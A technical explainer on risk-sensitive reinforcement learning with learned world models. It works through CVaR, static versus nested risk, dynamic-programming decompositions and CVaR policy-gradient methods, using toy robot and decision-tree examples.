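# Risk-sensitive planning with learned models: CVaR, return distributions and worst-case rollouts

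## Learned models, rollouts and measures of tail risk

Risk-sensitive planning with learned models is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns how to behave from numerical rewards. The agent uses a predictive model of its environment, fitted to data, to estimate the results of different courses of action. Most such agents choose the course with the best average result, but a risk-sensitive agent chooses the one whose bad results are least bad. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance and averages the worst few per cent of cases.

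Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives a medical example of why choosing by average outcome may be a mistake. An aggressive treatment can work best for most patients but seriously harm a minority. A milder treatment that avoids this harm may be preferable, even if most patients do slightly worse on it. But if the minority is small enough, the aggressive treatment has the better average outcome.

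### A robot at a fork

Suppose a delivery robot can take either a short path across ice or a long, dry one. It loses one point for every minute of travel and gains 20 points on delivery. If it falls and breaks, it loses another 10 points and the run ends.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The robot's state is its position and whether it is intact.

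One run from start to finish is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ below 1, later rewards count for less. The robot's errand is short, so γ = 1 will do, and a delivery after eight minutes has a return of 20 − 8 = 12. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the mean return from that state onwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation,

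V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The sum is an average, which is why ordinary planning is neutral towards risk: a one-in-ten disaster enters with a weight of one tenth and a good enough result in the other nine cases can cancel it.

Suppose that ten runs on each path end as follows, from worst to best. The last row will matter further on.

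| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy path, return | −20 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Dry path, return | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Worst-case weight at α = 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return of −20 comes from an errand on which the robot walked for ten minutes and then broke. The icy path has a mean return of 8 and the dry path a mean of 7, so an agent that maximises the mean chooses the icy path and breaks on one errand in ten.

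One remedy is to keep maximising the mean but enlarge the penalty for breaking the robot. Taking off another 20 points lowers the icy path's mean to 6, below that of the dry path. Rigter objects that reward functions are already hard to design, and that large artificial penalties make it hard to tell what the algorithm is optimising, especially when the original rewards had a clear meaning. A risk measure leaves the rewards unchanged and changes how the agent summarises their distribution.

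### What a learned model is for

The robot does not know T, but it can have a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A learned model is a table or a neural network that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Developers usually train it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it to give the recorded next states the highest possible probability. For a table, this amounts to counting. If the robot crossed the ice fifty times and fell five times, the table puts the probability of a fall at one in ten. For a robot that sees through a camera, the model first compresses each image into a short vector and then predicts how the vector changes. Such models are often called world models.

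A learned model lets an agent simulate experience without acting in the real environment. From a starting state, the policy picks an action, the model samples a next state and a reward, and the loop repeats from the sampled state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model generates. Sampling is essential for measuring risk, because a model that always predicts the most likely next state yields a single return per plan instead of a distribution with a tail.

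Models matter most where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. The model will be wrong where the data are thin, and optimisation steers the policy towards actions whose reward the model overestimates. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) call this characteristic failure "model exploitation" in *One Risk to Rule Them All*.

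Agents use a learned model in two ways. In one, rollouts serve as training data for a policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe a good recent example, Dreamer 4. They trained its model on recorded video of the game Minecraft, froze it, and then improved the policy only on rollouts that start from situations in the dataset. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from offline data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The rollouts are far shorter than that, so a separate part of the network estimates the value of what comes after a rollout ends. With the discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its size. Nothing in this method gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The policy update depends on whether a result fell short of the predicted value,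 but not on how far it fell short.

A more cautious version starts each rollout from a state in the dataset and runs it for only a few steps, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction and errors compound. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and generated transitions. Rigter and colleagues build their offline method on this scheme.

The other use is to look ahead at decision time. At the fork, the robot generates rollouts for "ice" and for "dry", compares them, takes one step of the better plan and replans from where it ends up. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this planning at each step with the Dreamer approach, and notes that planning over a fixed horizon tends to be short-sighted unless a value function estimates the return beyond that horizon. Lookahead also requires more computation at every decision, so it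 is slower than using a policy trained in advance.

Either way, the agent gets a collection of predicted returns for each option and has to reduce each collection to a single number to compare the options.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The simplest measure of the lower tail is value at risk (VaR) at level α, the α-quantile of the return. For the icy path at α = 0.2, it separates the worst two runs from the other eight. Any number from 4 to 9 does that, and conventions differ on which to report. Rigter and colleagues use the lower end, 4, while *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the upper end, 9. The choice rarely matters. A more serious defect is that VaR does not depend on how low the returns below it are. If the broken robot had a return of −2,000 instead of −20, VaR would be the same.

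CVaR fixes this by averaging over the tail. It has three equivalent forms, and planning papers use all of them. Below, CVaR applies once, to the return of the whole trajectory (static risk), rather than at every step (nested risk).

The first form is the average of the lowest quantiles. For a return Z,

CVaR(Z) = (1/α) · ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, with u running from 0 to α.

For ten equally likely returns and α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two lowest. This is (−20 + 4)/2 = −8 for the icy path and (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 for the dry path. An agent that maximises CVaR at this level therefore takes the dry path, although the icy path has the higher mean. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean of all ten returns, and at α = 0.1 it is the lowest return.

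The second form is a maximisation over a threshold b:

CVaR(Z) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − Z, 0)] }.

Here E stands for the mean. The formula credits the agent with b and then charges it, at a rate of 1/α, for the average amount by which returns fall short of b. On the icy list with α = 0.2, the charge comes to half the total shortfall:

- b = 0: the shortfall is 20, and the expression equals 0 − 10 = −10.
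- b = 4: the shortfall is 24 + 0, and the expression equals 4 − 12 = −8.
- b = 9: the shortfall is 29 + 5, and the expression equals 9 − 17 = −8.
- b = 10: the shortfall is 30 + 6 + 1, and the expression equals 10 − 18.5 = −8.5.

The maximum is −8, as before, and every b from 4 to 9 attains it. Raising b by one point adds one point to the expression and subtracts the fraction of returns below b, divided by α. So the expression rises while that fraction is smaller than α, stays level where the two are equal, and falls after that, which puts the maximum at VaR.

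*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced this form for investment portfolios. The paper works with losses, so the bad tail is the upper one and the formula becomes a minimisation. It also labels the level by its complement, so its 0.95 is an α of 0.05 here. The form lets one optimise the decision and b together without first finding the quantile, and it also yields VaR. With a finite set of sampled outcomes and losses that depend linearly on the decision, the whole problem becomes a linear program.

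The third form is a worst case. Give each outcome a weight ξ that multiplies its probability. The weights must lie between 0 and 1/α and must average to 1 under the original probabilities, so that the result is again a probability distribution. CVaR is the lowest mean that any such reweighting can produce:

CVaR(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξ · Z], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The set of permitted reweightings is called the risk envelope. At α = 0.2 no weight may exceed 5, so no run on the icy path can have a probability above 0.5. The mean is lowest when the runs that return −20 and 4 each have probability 0.5 and the other eight have probability 0, which gives −10 + 2 = −8. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) sets the same cap for losses and describes CVaR as an adversarially reweighted expectation. For the robot, CVaR at 0.2 is the mean return in the worst world in which no outcome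 is more than five times as likely as the model predicts.

When the tail does not contain a whole number of runs, the last run counts only in part. At α = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half runs. The cap is now 4, so −20 and 4 each get a probability of 0.4, and the next run, 9, gets the remaining 0.2. CVaR is −8 + 1.6 + 1.8 = −4.6. The common shorthand for CVaR, "the mean of all returns at or below VaR", would average the three runs in full and give about −2.3. The shorthand is reliable only for continuous distributions, whereas *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) points out that the threshold form holds without that assumption. Planners that use a handful of sampled rollouts always work with discrete distributions.

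### Coherence, and two relatives of CVaR

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". For returns, where higher is better, the first property is that an option scores at least as high as another if it does at least as well in every circumstance. Second, adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score. Third, doubling every return doubles the score. Fourth, two ventures taken together score no lower than the sum of their separate scores, since a bad result in one may coincide with a good result in the other.

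CVaR is coherent and VaR is not, because VaR breaks the last rule. Suppose two robots work independently, and each has a 15% chance of a return of −20 and otherwise a return of 10. At α = 0.2, each has a VaR of 10, because a failure is less likely than α. The chance that at least one robot fails is about 28%, so the VaR of their joint return is −10, which is lower than the sum of their individual VaRs, 20. The CVaR is −12.5 for each robot and about −13.4 for the pair, which is well above the sum of the individual CVaRs, −25. Another popular score, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, breaks the first rule, because improving the best outcomes can raise the variance enough to lower the score.

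Planners rely more on a second meaning of coherence. Rigter and colleagues explain that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst-case mean over some suitable set of reweightings, called its risk envelope. A method that samples from reweighted outcomes can therefore replace CVaR with another coherent measure by changing the envelope.

The Wang measure and spectral measures are two recurring alternatives. The Wang measure changes each cumulative probability τ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and takes the mean of the resulting distribution. A positive η gives more weight to low returns without discarding the high ones. A spectral measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles, with weights that never increase from low quantiles to high ones. CVaR is the spectral measure that gives equal weight to quantiles below α and no weight to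 those above it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The spread in predicted returns has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. A robot crossing ice would sometimes slip even if it had a perfect model of the ice. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. If the robot has crossed the ice only twice, it cannot distinguish a slip rate of one in five from one in fifty. More crossings would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric uncertainty.

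A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of models on the same data from different starting points and measure how much their predictions disagree. The predictions tend to disagree more where data are scarce. However, this measure can miss errors that the models share, because models trained on the same unrepresentative data can all make the same mistake.

If the agent draws each prediction from a randomly chosen member, the pooled distribution includes both the environment's randomness and the uncertainty about the model, so a tail objective penalises both. Rigter and colleagues work out the case of normal distributions, in which the variances add. If each member predicts a standard deviation of 3 points and the members' means differ with a standard deviation of 4, the pooled standard deviation is 5. For a normal distribution, CVaR at α = 0.2 lies about 1.4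 standard deviations below the mean. That is 7 points below the mean for the pooled distribution, compared with 4.2 for the environment's randomness alone.

Rigter distinguishes risk-sensitive planning from robust planning. A robust planner assigns no probabilities to the plausible models and prepares for the worst of them, which can greatly reduce performance in ordinary cases to guard against a very unlikely one. A risk-sensitive planner weighs each case by its probability, so it depends on those probabilities being roughly right.

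The agent computes CVaR only from the model's distribution, so a tail objective can't protect the robot from bad outcomes missing from that distribution. If the true chance of a fall is one in ten, a record of ten crossings will contain no falls about 35% of the time, and a model that estimates probabilities by counting will then put the probability of a fall at zero. If an ordinary 12 replaces the −20 in the icy list, the two worst returns become 4 and 9, and CVaR at 0.2 rises from −8 to 6.5. That is higher than the dry path's 5.5, so even an agent that considers only the tail prefers the icy path. Reweighting doesn't help, because multiplying the fall's estimated probability by five still gives zero. Giving the fall some probability isn't enough either. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows with a one-step example that an error in that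 probability can be multiplied by 1/α in CVaR.

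## Risk of the whole trajectory or risk at every step

An agent that maximises the mean return can plan backwards from the end of a run. It finds the best action in each of the last states, replaces each state with a single number, and then does the same one step earlier. This procedure, called dynamic programming, works because the overall mean is the mean of the branch means. CVaR lacks this property, because whether a run belongs to the worst tenth depends on the rewards it collected earlier and on how the runs that took other branches turned out.

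### A plan that reverses midway

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) use a small decision tree to show the problem. In state A, the agent can accept a guaranteed return of −4 or move on. If it moves on, it gets a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and lands in state B with probability 0.1. In B, it chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The CVaR level α is 0.1.

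| Plan | Returns, seen from A | CVaR, seen from A | CVaR, seen from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on, play safe in B | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Move on, gamble in B | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 0.7 | −2 |

From A, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that pass through B, so CVaR averages over everything that can happen there. For the gamble, that average is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the agent applies the same α again at B, it considers only the worst tenth of outcomes from B, and for the gamble these all return −2. It therefore abandons the planned gamble and takes the safe action, even though the gamble was better by the standard it started with. This kind of reversal is called time inconsistency.

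Many algorithms apply one fixed α in every state to the distribution of remaining returns, which is easy when the agent's value function predicts that distribution. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, object that the resulting policy may not maximise the CVaR of the whole trajectory or any other consistent objective. In the tree, such an agent gets a CVaR of 0 when 0.7 was possible.

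### Keeping a running budget

The standard repair dates from 2011 and is due to Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (average value at risk is another name for CVaR). It starts from the threshold form of CVaR. If Z is the return, the best achievable CVaR is

max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over policies of E[max(b − Z, 0)] }.

For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below b. That is an ordinary mean, so dynamic programming applies, with one addition. An agent that has already earned r and wants to reach b in total needs b − r from the rest of the run. This remaining budget is all it has to remember about the past. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, write out the recursion for runs of fixed length without discounting:

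- At the end of the run, V(s, b) = max(b, 0).
- Before that, V(s, b) = min over a of E[ V(s′, b − r) ].

Here V is an expected shortfall, so lower is better. A policy that uses only the state and the remaining budget provably does as well as any policy that uses the complete history. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that discounting doesn't require a second extra variable. It is enough to rescale the budget to (b − r)/γ at every step and multiply the next value by γ.

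In state B of the tree, with a budget b between 0 and 1, the safe action has a shortfall of b and the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.1 · (b + 2). The gamble is therefore better once b exceeds about 0.22. The last step is to search over the starting budget, assuming that the agent moves on from A:

- b = 0: the agent would play safe in B, and the expression is 0.
- b = 0.2: it would still play safe, and the expression is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.
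- b = 0.5: it would gamble, and the expression is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.
- b = 1: it would gamble, and the expression is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- b = 3: it would gamble, and the expression is 3 − 11.3 = −8.3.

The maximum is 0.7, and every b from 1 to 2 attains it. An agent that starts with b = 1 arrives in B with its budget still at 1 and gambles, as planned. If it had picked up a reward of 1 on the way, its budget in B would be 0 and the safe action would be better. The best action in B therefore depends on past rewards, so a table with one action per state can't represent the optimal policy.

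In the example, the expression stays at 0 for every b between 0 and 0.22 before rising. A search that only makes small improvements can therefore stall on the inferior plan, so the planner has to scan the whole range of b. It also has to divide the budget into a grid or approximate V with a function, because the budget is continuous even when the environment has only a few states. However, α doesn't appear in the recursion, so one table covering all budgets works for every level of risk aversion, and only the search over b has to be repeated. The method is still in use. The planner in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* applies it to rewards that the agent infers from human comparisons.

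### Nested risk

The alternative is to change the objective so that dynamic programming works directly. Nested CVaR replaces the mean in the Bellman equation with CVaR:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[ r + γ · V(s′) ].

The agent first computes the CVaR of the last step, treats that number as the value of the state, and applies CVaR again one step earlier. Andrzej Ruszczyński derived equations of this kind for a general class of risk measures in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that an optimal policy needs only the current state. Applying the equation repeatedly converges to the optimal values. Plans can't reverse, because the agent assigns B the same value in A as it does on reaching B. In the tree, the nested agent values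 B at 0 and plans the safe action from the start. It is consistent, but it never considers the plan that scored 0.7.

Nested risk suits a learned model because the equation needs only the distribution of the next reward and next state, which the model predicts. The agent can draw possible next states, look up the value of each, and average the lowest values. It doesn't need complete rollouts or a record of past rewards. The nested value is harder to compute without a model. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* that a learned distribution of total returns doesn't generally yield it, and that many earlier methods therefore learned a model. One is 1R2R, the offline method of Rigter and colleagues. Luo and Delage's own algorithm avoids the model by learning the VaR and CVaR of the next step's value for each state and action.

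### How the caution compounds

Suppose a run has two independent steps, each of which loses 1 point with probability 0.1. The total is −2 with probability 0.01, −1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs consists of the 1% that lose twice and another 9% that lose once, so static CVaR is

(0.01 · (−2) + 0.09 · (−1)) / 0.1 = −1.1.

The nested calculation starts with the second step. The worst 10% of outcomes at that step are all losses of 1, so its CVaR is −1 whatever happened at the first step. The first step also has a CVaR of −1, so the nested CVaR is −1 + (−1) = −2. This is the value the plan would have if both losses were certain, although the probability of losing at both steps is 1%.

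Static CVaR reweights trajectories and can multiply the probability of each by at most 1/α, which is 10 here. Nested CVaR can multiply the probability of each transition by 1/α, so over H steps it can multiply the probability of a trajectory by up to (1/α)^H. For the run that loses twice, this factor is 100, which raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. With ten such steps, the mean is −1 and static CVaR is about −2.8, but nested CVaR is −10. This is the result of ten losses in a row, which happens once in ten billion runs.

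A modified version of Gagne and Dayan's tree shows the effect on decisions. Either action at B now has an additional 10% chance of leading to a further state, from which two more unlikely transitions end in a return of −5. The probability of that outcome from B is 0.001, so it barely affects static CVaR. In the nested calculation, −5 is the worst tenth at each stage and passes unchanged back to A. The nested agent therefore accepts the certain −4 at the start, although moving on would give a return below −4 only once in 10,000 runs.

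Nested CVaR can also make a series of favourable bets look worse as the series gets longer. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) considers a chain of stages that each pay +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, one stage has a CVaR of −1. With four stages, static CVaR rises to about 0.9 because a run of losses becomes unlikely, whereas nested CVaR falls to −4.

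With a learned model, nested CVaR depends on the length of a time step, which is often just an engineering choice. Take a run of 100 steps, each of which adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard deviation of the total is 10 points, and static CVaR at α = 0.2 is 14 points below the mean. Nested CVaR subtracts 1.4 points at every step, for a total of 140 points below the mean. If the model covered the same run in a single step, the two measures would agree.

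Nested CVaR is harsher than static CVaR when many small losses can add up, but it can be milder when a single failure ends the run. Gagne and Dayan's second paper also has a problem in which the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it survives every step, with a 5% chance of failure at each. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR raises the failure rate at each step from 5% to 50%, so the value of two steps is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. Static CVaR is only 0.025, because 9.75% of runs fail and these make up almost all of the worst tenth. Static CVaR multiplies the probability of failure at either step by 10. Nested CVaR also multiplies the probability of failure at the first step by 10, but at the second by only about 5, because it has already made surviving the first step less likely.

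### Tracking the risk level instead of the budget

A second way to plan for static CVaR starts from its worst-case form. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that static CVaR equals the mean return against an imaginary adversary who multiplies transition probabilities at every step. The product of the multipliers along a trajectory can be at most 1/α. In the example with two possible losses, the adversary can make the first loss certain by multiplying its probability by 10. This reaches the limit, so the second step keeps its ordinary mean of −0.1, and the total is −1.1, as before.

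The agent can keep track of how much of the allowance is left through a variable risk level y, which starts at α. If the adversary multiplies the probability of next state s′ by ξ(s′), the level in s′ becomes y · ξ(s′). A level of 1 means that nothing is left and the agent is back to ordinary means. Pichler (2011) had already shown that CVaR splits up over time in this way if one gives up the constant risk level. Chow and colleagues turned the result into a Bellman equation for choosing actions:

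V(s, y) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y · ξ(s′)) ],

where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and their average is 1. Compared with the budget, y has the advantage of always lying between 0 and 1, so a modest grid with interpolation is enough. The paper also stated that one computation gives the optimal policy for all risk levels and starting states. Other researchers took up the method for problems such as planning the motion of automated vehicles.

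However, the method can give the wrong answer. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1 the agent can choose a safe action that returns 0 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If it plays safe, the worst half of runs return 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, CVaR is −14, so the best achievable value is 0.

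The equation gives 4. With these numbers, the risk level in state 1 happens to equal the probability that the adversary assigns to state 1. The equation lets the agent choose its action after seeing that level:

| Adversary's probability for state 1 | Value if the agent plays safe | Value if it gambles | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
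| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The adversary's best choice is 0.6, which gives 4. But the adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR. A real agent in state 1 has to choose an action without learning any adversary's choice, so each action has to be judged by its own worst case, which is 0 for the safe action (last row) and −14 for the gamble (first row). In general, the minimum of the better values is at least as high as the better of the two minima, and here it is higher (4 rather than 0). A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. According to Hau and colleagues, the decomposition remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level, and the budget method is unaffected. A similar decomposition does find optimal policies for VaR, because it has a second maximisation in place of the adversary's minimisation, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result.

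Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to evaluating policies that depend on y. In the counterexample, suppose the policy plays safe in state 1 when the level is 0.6 or lower and gambles above that. The agent arrives with a level of 0.6 and plays safe. The true worst half of its runs are those through state 1, and counting only those requires a level of 1 there. But at that level the policy would gamble. No assignment of levels fits both the true worst case and the action taken, so the recursion leaves out the worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that for such policies the computed value is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

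They also prove that a single policy can't, in general, be optimal for all risk levels. In a problem with three actions, the optimal plans for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all bring the agent to the same state with the same level, 0.5, but each requires a different action there. Their proof covers deterministic policies. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

### Choosing between static and nested risk

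Static CVaR is easier to interpret than nested CVaR. A user who wants the worst tenth of deliveries to go as well as possible has described static CVaR at 0.1, and can check the result by running the policy and sorting the returns. A nested value of −2 has no comparably simple description.

Gagne and Dayan's first paper illustrates the difference with a grid. The agent earns 3 for leaving on the right and loses 2 for leaving on the left. Each move may push it down a row, and it loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Moving right is twice as likely to push it down as moving left. At α = 0.18, the static agent heads for the right exit from every square, while the nested agent heads left at once and accepts the loss of 2. An agent that applies the same α afresh in each state sets out for the right exit but turns back once it slips to a lower row. The static policy may not be exactly optimal, because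 Gagne and Dayan computed it with the method of Chow and colleagues two years before the counterexample to that method appeared.

The static agent's persistence also makes some people uneasy. In the bottom row, right above the drop, it still moves towards the goal, although an agent that started there with the same α would leave on the left. The unlucky runs already belong to the tail, and within the tail the static objective averages over good and bad endings. After good luck, the agent becomes more careful. More generally, Deng and colleagues write that a static objective may let the agent enter catastrophic states as long as the risk to the total remains acceptable. This is a reason to prefer nested risk if the person responsible for a robot cares about how it behaves from now on, rather than about an average over runs that might have happened.

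Model errors can also be a reason to prefer nested risk. Both objectives protect against a model whose probabilities are somewhat wrong, but static CVaR assumes a limit on the total error per trajectory, while nested CVaR allows the same error at every step. If a learned model underestimates how slippery ice is, it does so on every icy square, so a limit on the total can be too optimistic for a long crossing. Nested risk, however, is too pessimistic because it assumes the worst permitted error at every step, and Chow and colleagues consider it very conservative for this reason.

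A planner can make nested risk less conservative by using a larger α at each step, but the right value depends on the problem. In the example with independent losses, a per-step α of 0.18 reproduces the static value of −1.1 for two steps. For ten steps, α must be about 0.35. A developer who uses nested risk because it is easier to compute can still measure the finished policy's static CVaR on complete trajectories and adjust the per-step α until the two objectives roughly agree.

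## Training policies and value functions on the tail of imagined returns

The planning methods above store a value for every state, and some store a separate one for each budget or risk level. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for that, so it needs a neural network for the policy (the actor) and usually another for the value function (the critic). Both networks learn from sampled trajectories, so risk aversion has to come from the training signal.

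### Policy gradients for CVaR

An ordinary policy gradient method runs the policy many times and then adjusts its parameters, so that actions from runs with high returns become more likely and actions from runs with low returns become less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent for static CVaR. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate N rollouts with the current policy.
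2. Sort them by return, and take the return at rank αN (rounded up) as the estimate v of VaR.
3. Discard every rollout with a return above v.
4. Change the policy's parameters in the direction (1/(αN)) · Σ (R − v) · Σ ∇log π(a | s), where the first sum runs over the remaining rollouts, R is a rollout's return, and the second sum runs over its steps.

The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. In the tail, R − v is never positive, so each rollout pushes the policy away from the actions it contains, more strongly the further its return is below v. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.05, only 50 rollouts are in the tail, and the best of these has a weight of zero. In the ten runs on the icy path at α = 0.2, v is 4. The run that returned 4 has a weight of zero, so the whole update comes from the one run with a fall, which has a weight of −24.

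In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting any constant from the returns doesn't change the result on average. In the CVaR gradient, the constant has to be VaR, because changing the policy also moves the boundary of the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that omitting VaR causes an error that more samples don't remove. On the dry path, for example, the two lowest returns are 5 and 6, so without the subtraction both weights would be positive and the update would make the two worst runs more likely.

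The estimate is biased because v comes from the same rollouts, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Noise is a bigger problem, since the average covers only αN rollouts. Tamar and colleagues reduced the noise with importance sampling, which clearly improved their results. Importance sampling generates rollouts from a distribution with more bad outcomes, then corrects the weights.

### When good rollouts never reach the tail

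Suppose the robot is early in training. In 900 of 1,000 rollouts it wanders until time runs out, with a return of −30, and in the other 100 it happens to deliver the parcel. At α = 0.05, all 50 rollouts in the tail have a return of −30. v is also −30, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. The update makes no use of the 100 successful rollouts. The weights stay at zero until fewer than 5% of rollouts fail, so the update can't bring the failure rate down to that level.

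Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, credit Greenberg and colleagues with naming this "blindness to success" in 2022. Learning can suffer even if the returns in the tail differ. The policy learns from the worst rollouts which actions to avoid, but the update can't distinguish luck from better actions in the best rollouts.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy was to maximise the mean at first and then gradually lower α to its target. Mead and colleagues object that the policy can get stuck near the risk-neutral solution if the risk-averse one is very different. Greenberg and colleagues also sampled difficult conditions more often, which requires control over the environment's randomness. An agent that draws next states from its own model has that control.

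### Return capping and quantile gradients

Mead and colleagues keep every rollout but cap its return at C, and train the policy to maximise the mean of min(R, C). They prove that the result maximises CVaR if C equals the VaR of the best policy. The method follows from the threshold form of CVaR. Because min(R, b) equals b − max(b − R, 0), maximising the capped mean for a fixed b is equivalent to minimising the expected shortfall below b.

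For the robot at α = 0.2, the dry path is better and has a VaR of 6. Capping all returns at 6 gives a mean of 3.2 for the icy path and 5.9 for the dry path, so the ranking is correct. A cap that is too high brings back the preference for the better average. With a cap of 12, the means are 7.4 for the icy path and 7 for the dry path, so the agent would choose the icy path.

The best policy's VaR is unknown at the start, so the algorithm moves C a small step towards the current policy's VaR after every update. For the wandering robot, C would still settle at −30. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for C, slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. A robot that stays at its base has a return of 0, so the minimum could be 1. Each delivery then counts as 1 and each failure as −30, and the policy can learn from the difference. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum because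 it can't exceed the best policy's VaR. Setting the minimum slightly higher assumes that the best policy's VaR is at least that high.

The algorithm also spreads the capped return over the steps. It caps the total reward so far at C and replaces each step's reward with the change in this capped total, so an ordinary policy gradient algorithm can assign credit to individual actions. The policy receives the total reward so far as an input because the best action can depend on it.

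One of Mead and colleagues' test problems is a betting game with six rounds. The agent starts with 16 tokens and wins each bet with probability 0.8. Betting everything each time gives the highest average gain, about 250 tokens, but loses all the tokens in 74% of games. They report that return capping consistently outperformed the baselines across their test problems, which also included driving on a road network and mazes with a guarded shortcut.

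In their 2026 paper on quantile gradients, Luo and Delage add a second term to the CVaR objective, the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. This average equals CVaR, so the best policy stays the same, but the new term has a different gradient because VaR allows a form of dynamic programming that uses every step of every rollout.

Luo and Delage's critic predicts the quantiles of the remaining return in each state. For each rollout, the algorithm draws a starting level between 0 and α and looks up the corresponding quantile. After each step, it subtracts the reward, divides by the discount factor, and finds the level whose quantile in the new state matches the result. An action gains credit if the outcome lies above the predicted quantile and loses credit if it lies below. Good rollouts therefore affect the policy from the start of training. Luo and Delage leave open whether this part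 of the algorithm converges from an arbitrary starting point, but its weight can shrink to zero during training.

Luo and Delage compared the methods with ten random seeds and only 20 rollouts per update, so at α = 0.1 the plain CVaR gradient had two rollouts in its tail. In a maze where the shortest path crosses a square with a very noisy reward, the plain gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping learned policies with high returns but didn't always find the longer, safe path, even though Luo and Delage had supplied the correct cap. Their own method found that path quickly and reliably. In a simulated lunar landing at α = 0.2, only their method learned to land almost always on the side without the noise. In a pendulum-balancing task, the plain gradient learned slowly but did avoid the noisy region.

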